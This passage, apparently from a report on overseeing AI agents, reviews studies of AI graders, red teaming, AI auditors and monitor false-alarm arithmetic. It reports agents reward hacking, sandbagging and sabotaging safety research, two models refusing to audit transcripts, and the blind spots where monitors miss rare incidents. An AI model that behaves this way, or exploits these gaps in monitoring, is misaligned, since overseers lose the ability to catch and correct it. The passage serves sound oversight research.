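Reports from ordinary use suggest the same. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 cases, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the request for approval didn't make clear what the command would do. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review when they were in a hurry. A long record of approvals may therefore reflect habit or fatigue more than the agent's trustworthiness.

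There is little evidence about how institutions supervise agents over months or years. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises most research on oversight as either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks. Laboratory figures such as 39% are better treated as evidence that people miss a lot than as an estimate of how much a trained inspector would miss.

### Automated graders and expert graders

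AI graders do well when experts have already written the grading criteria. *PRBench* (2025) compared models with experts at judging whether answers to 101 professional tasks met each criterion. Two models agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. Both models scored about 0.60 on Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, and the experts scored 0.59. A third, smaller model scored 0.54.

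An AI grader's agreement with experts is weaker evidence of its ability when the experts disagree with each other. Suppose two reviewers give a piece of work 2 and 4 points, and researchers average these into a "human" score of 3. A machine that gives it a 3 agrees perfectly with the average, while each reviewer is a point away. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) finds that pooling scores this way often makes AI graders appear to match or surpass people.

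Who wrote the work being graded also matters. In *BenGER* (2026), a study of legal reasoning in German law, an AI grader's marks averaged within 0.01 points of the human reviewers' marks. On a stricter test of whether it could replace an expert, the grader passed on answers written by people but failed on answers from language models. The sample was small, but an overseer of AI has to grade the kind of work on which the grader failed.

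In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o marked models' attempts at the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. It gave higher scores than the human committee and largely overlooked the legal and logical weaknesses that the committee had pointed out. Newer models would probably do better, so this is weak evidence about present error rates, but such leniency is worrying in an overseer.

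*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) deals more directly with questions that no rule settles. Three examiners and 26 models graded 15 answers from the Thai bar exam. Where the regulations specified how to mark an answer, all 29 largely agreed. Where they did not, the examiners split between two coherent readings, and 22 of the models came close to the majority's. A regulator that saw only the models' marks could easily conclude that the rules were clear, whereas the examiners' marks would have shown that someone needed to choose between the two readings.

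### Automated and human red teams

Automated tools have an advantage over people in attacking AI systems because they can try far more approaches. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compared manual and automated attempts on the same challenges. Automated attempts succeeded more often on most of them, especially those that required systematic search. People sometimes did better when a challenge required a creative idea.

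The comparison is somewhat unfair to both people and automated methods. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out that open contests attract both experts and beginners, so an average success rate understates what skilled people can do. Automated methods may make orders of magnitude more attempts, so a low success rate per attempt can hide many successful attacks. A sponsor would learn more by comparing how many distinct failures each finds for the same money or in the same time.

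*Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that automation should support human testers, partly so that they keep developing their skills. Red teaming also has no standard measure of success, so people still have to decide whether a thousand variations on one failure matter more than one new kind of failure.

### AI systems that audit other models

Independent investigators already depend on AI to read the records that AI agents leave. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes METR's investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face, which involved about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million file fragments. METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis, which covered evidence that a small team could never have read. It then warned that its analysis agents were often unreliable and might have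 made errors that nobody had caught. Human investigators noticed a bias in one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

Hall and Thompson tested AI auditors on an earlier set of transcripts that human reviewers had labelled for METR. When set to wrongly flag 5% of innocent transcripts, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking, in which an agent cheats on its task, and about 80% of the sandbagging. Two recent models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to audit the transcripts. The test treats the human labels as correct, so any misconduct that a model found but the reviewers missed would count as a false alarm.

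*Audit tools of the trade* (2026) found that the results of an automated audit can depend on the context the auditing model receives. Two regulators using the same auditing software could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model, so they would need to publish the instructions they gave the software.

Automated monitoring also needs outside scrutiny. In October 2026, Rein and Kaufman reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research had found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents.

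### Ten incidents in a million runs

Even an accurate monitor can overwhelm its reviewers with false alarms if incidents are rare. Suppose a developer's agents complete a million runs a week, and ten of these involve a real incident. The monitor catches 90% of incidents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other runs. Each week it therefore flags nine real incidents and about 1,000 runs with no incident. Reviewing them all at ten minutes each takes about 168 hours.

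The developer needs six reviewers if each can spend 30 hours a week on alerts. If the million runs happen every day, it needs 28 reviewers on duty daily, each reading alerts for six hours. Ten minutes per alert is also optimistic. The participants who fixed hidden defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment spent longer than that on a single function, and some of the agent runs Anthropic investigated took more than ten hours of active work.

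Keeping reviewers attentive is harder than hiring enough of them. Only one alert in 112 is real, so a reviewer who reads 36 a day will see a real one about once every three working days. Someone who dismissed every alert unread would be right 99.1% of the time. If reviewers recognised real incidents as rarely as participants recognised hidden defects, they would confirm three or four of the nine among the alerts. The developer could then truthfully say that its monitor catches 90% of incidents, even though its staff would act on only about 35%.

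The table compares this monitor with two variations. One adds a second automated filter that keeps 90% of the real incidents and discards 90% of the false alarms. The other uses the rates Hall and Thompson found for sandbagging.

| Monitor | Real incidents flagged | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 9 | 1,000 | 1 in 112 | 168 hours |
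| Same monitor with a second filter | 8 | 100 | 1 in 13 | 18 hours |
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 5% | 8 | 50,000 | 1 in 6,250 | 8,300 hours |

The second filter cuts the work by almost 90% but misses about one more real incident. That is probably a good trade, since reviewers who see a real case in every 13 alerts have more reason to pay attention. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the developer would need almost 280 reviewers.

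A monitor that raises many false alarms can still show how common a problem is. If it flags a share *s* of bad runs, a share *f* of good runs and a share *F* of all runs, then the share of runs that are bad is (*F* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*). For example, if *s* is 80%, *f* is 5% and *F* is 6.5%, then 2% of runs are bad. This supports Hall and Thompson's view that AI auditors are extremely useful for measuring how widespread bad behaviour is, even where they can't be trusted to find every case. The method fails for very rare incidents. If the true value of *f* were 5.1% instead of 5%, the estimate would be off by about 0.13 percentage points. That error hardly matters when 2% of runs are bad, but it is more than a hundred times the true rate when ten in a million are.

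### Machines screen and people decide

The developer in the example uses automated systems to select which runs people see, and people then decide what to do about them. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a real system of this kind, with four layers of automated screening and investigation before a human response. This arrangement seems to be the only practical way to monitor millions of runs, and it keeps a person answerable for serious decisions.

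Using an automated screen to select what people review assumes that the screen passes on nearly everything important, that it sends few enough alerts for people to read properly, and that people will judge those alerts well. In Yan's experiment, the model referred every case of overreach, but people approved almost half of them, so this arrangement can fail even with a good screen. The screen's mistakes can also go unnoticed, because nobody sees what it discards.

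Developers' published figures don't yet rule this out. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* notes that OpenAI's monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. This proves little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag artificial attack transcripts, but not how many of these pass the later filters and reach a human reviewer. GovAI recommends that companies report the share that reaches human review and the share of model outputs they monitor. Neither figure would show whether reviewers made the right decision. A developer could measure that by mixing a few artificial cases into the real alerts, which would also give reviewers a reason to stay attentive.

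### People set standards and sample the work

People can instead write the standard, let a machine apply it to every case and check a sample of the results. The graders in *PRBench* applied criteria written by experts. *AutoAnalysis* went further by having AI agents search for papers, choose which to include and extract the numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues set the rules beforehand and reviewed 30 papers at each of three stages, which they describe as a sanity check, not a formal test of reliability.

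This division of labour uses people's time efficiently when faults are fairly common. If a machine gets 5% of its cases wrong, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one error. The repeat measurements in Gujarat had the same advantage, because false readings were common.

Random sampling is very unlikely to find rare incidents. In the volume example, the monitor misses one real incident among the roughly 999,000 runs it doesn't flag. A random check of 1,000 of those runs would have about a one in a thousand chance of finding it. Checkers can do better by concentrating on the riskiest runs, such as those in which an agent had access to the open internet, but only if they guess correctly where the danger is.

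The arrangement also depends on people being able to write a good enough standard. Where the Thai regulations did not settle a question, most of the models chose the same interpretation. A machine that does this will apply one answer to thousands of cases before any person has chosen it. A regulator could reduce this risk by having several people grade difficult cases separately before the machine starts, and treating their disagreements as gaps in the standard. The sample should also include work by AI systems, because a grader that is reliable on human work may not be reliable on AI work.

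### AI helps people examine the evidence

Some evidence is too long or technical for a person to follow alone, as in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. AI can help by summarising transcripts, finding relevant passages and suggesting explanations, while a person leads the inquiry and takes responsibility for its conclusions.

This works only if checking the assistant's claims is easier than doing the analysis from scratch. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance on AI when verifying an answer was much easier than solving the problem. An investigator can quickly confirm that an agent wrote a sentence the assistant quotes, but might have to read the whole transcript to confirm that the assistant hasn't overlooked a more important one.

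Independent tests can make up for some of a reviewer's weakness. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) found that weaker AI reviewers could audit stronger coding agents when they could run independent checks on the code. When no check was available, the reviewers could decline to give a verdict. The defects in the study were honest omissions, so the result is encouraging for ordinary mistakes but is weaker evidence about agents that are trying to hide something.

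AI help for human overseers has looked weakest against deliberate deception. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), machine-learning researchers spent about 90 minutes on the record of each experiment, with an AI-written audit report and an AI assistant to help them. They struggled to find the sabotage, although they knew that half of the experiments contained some. An inspector who expected sabotage in one experiment in a thousand would probably do worse. For the most important experiments, having a separate team repeat the work may be safer than giving an inspector more time to read the record.
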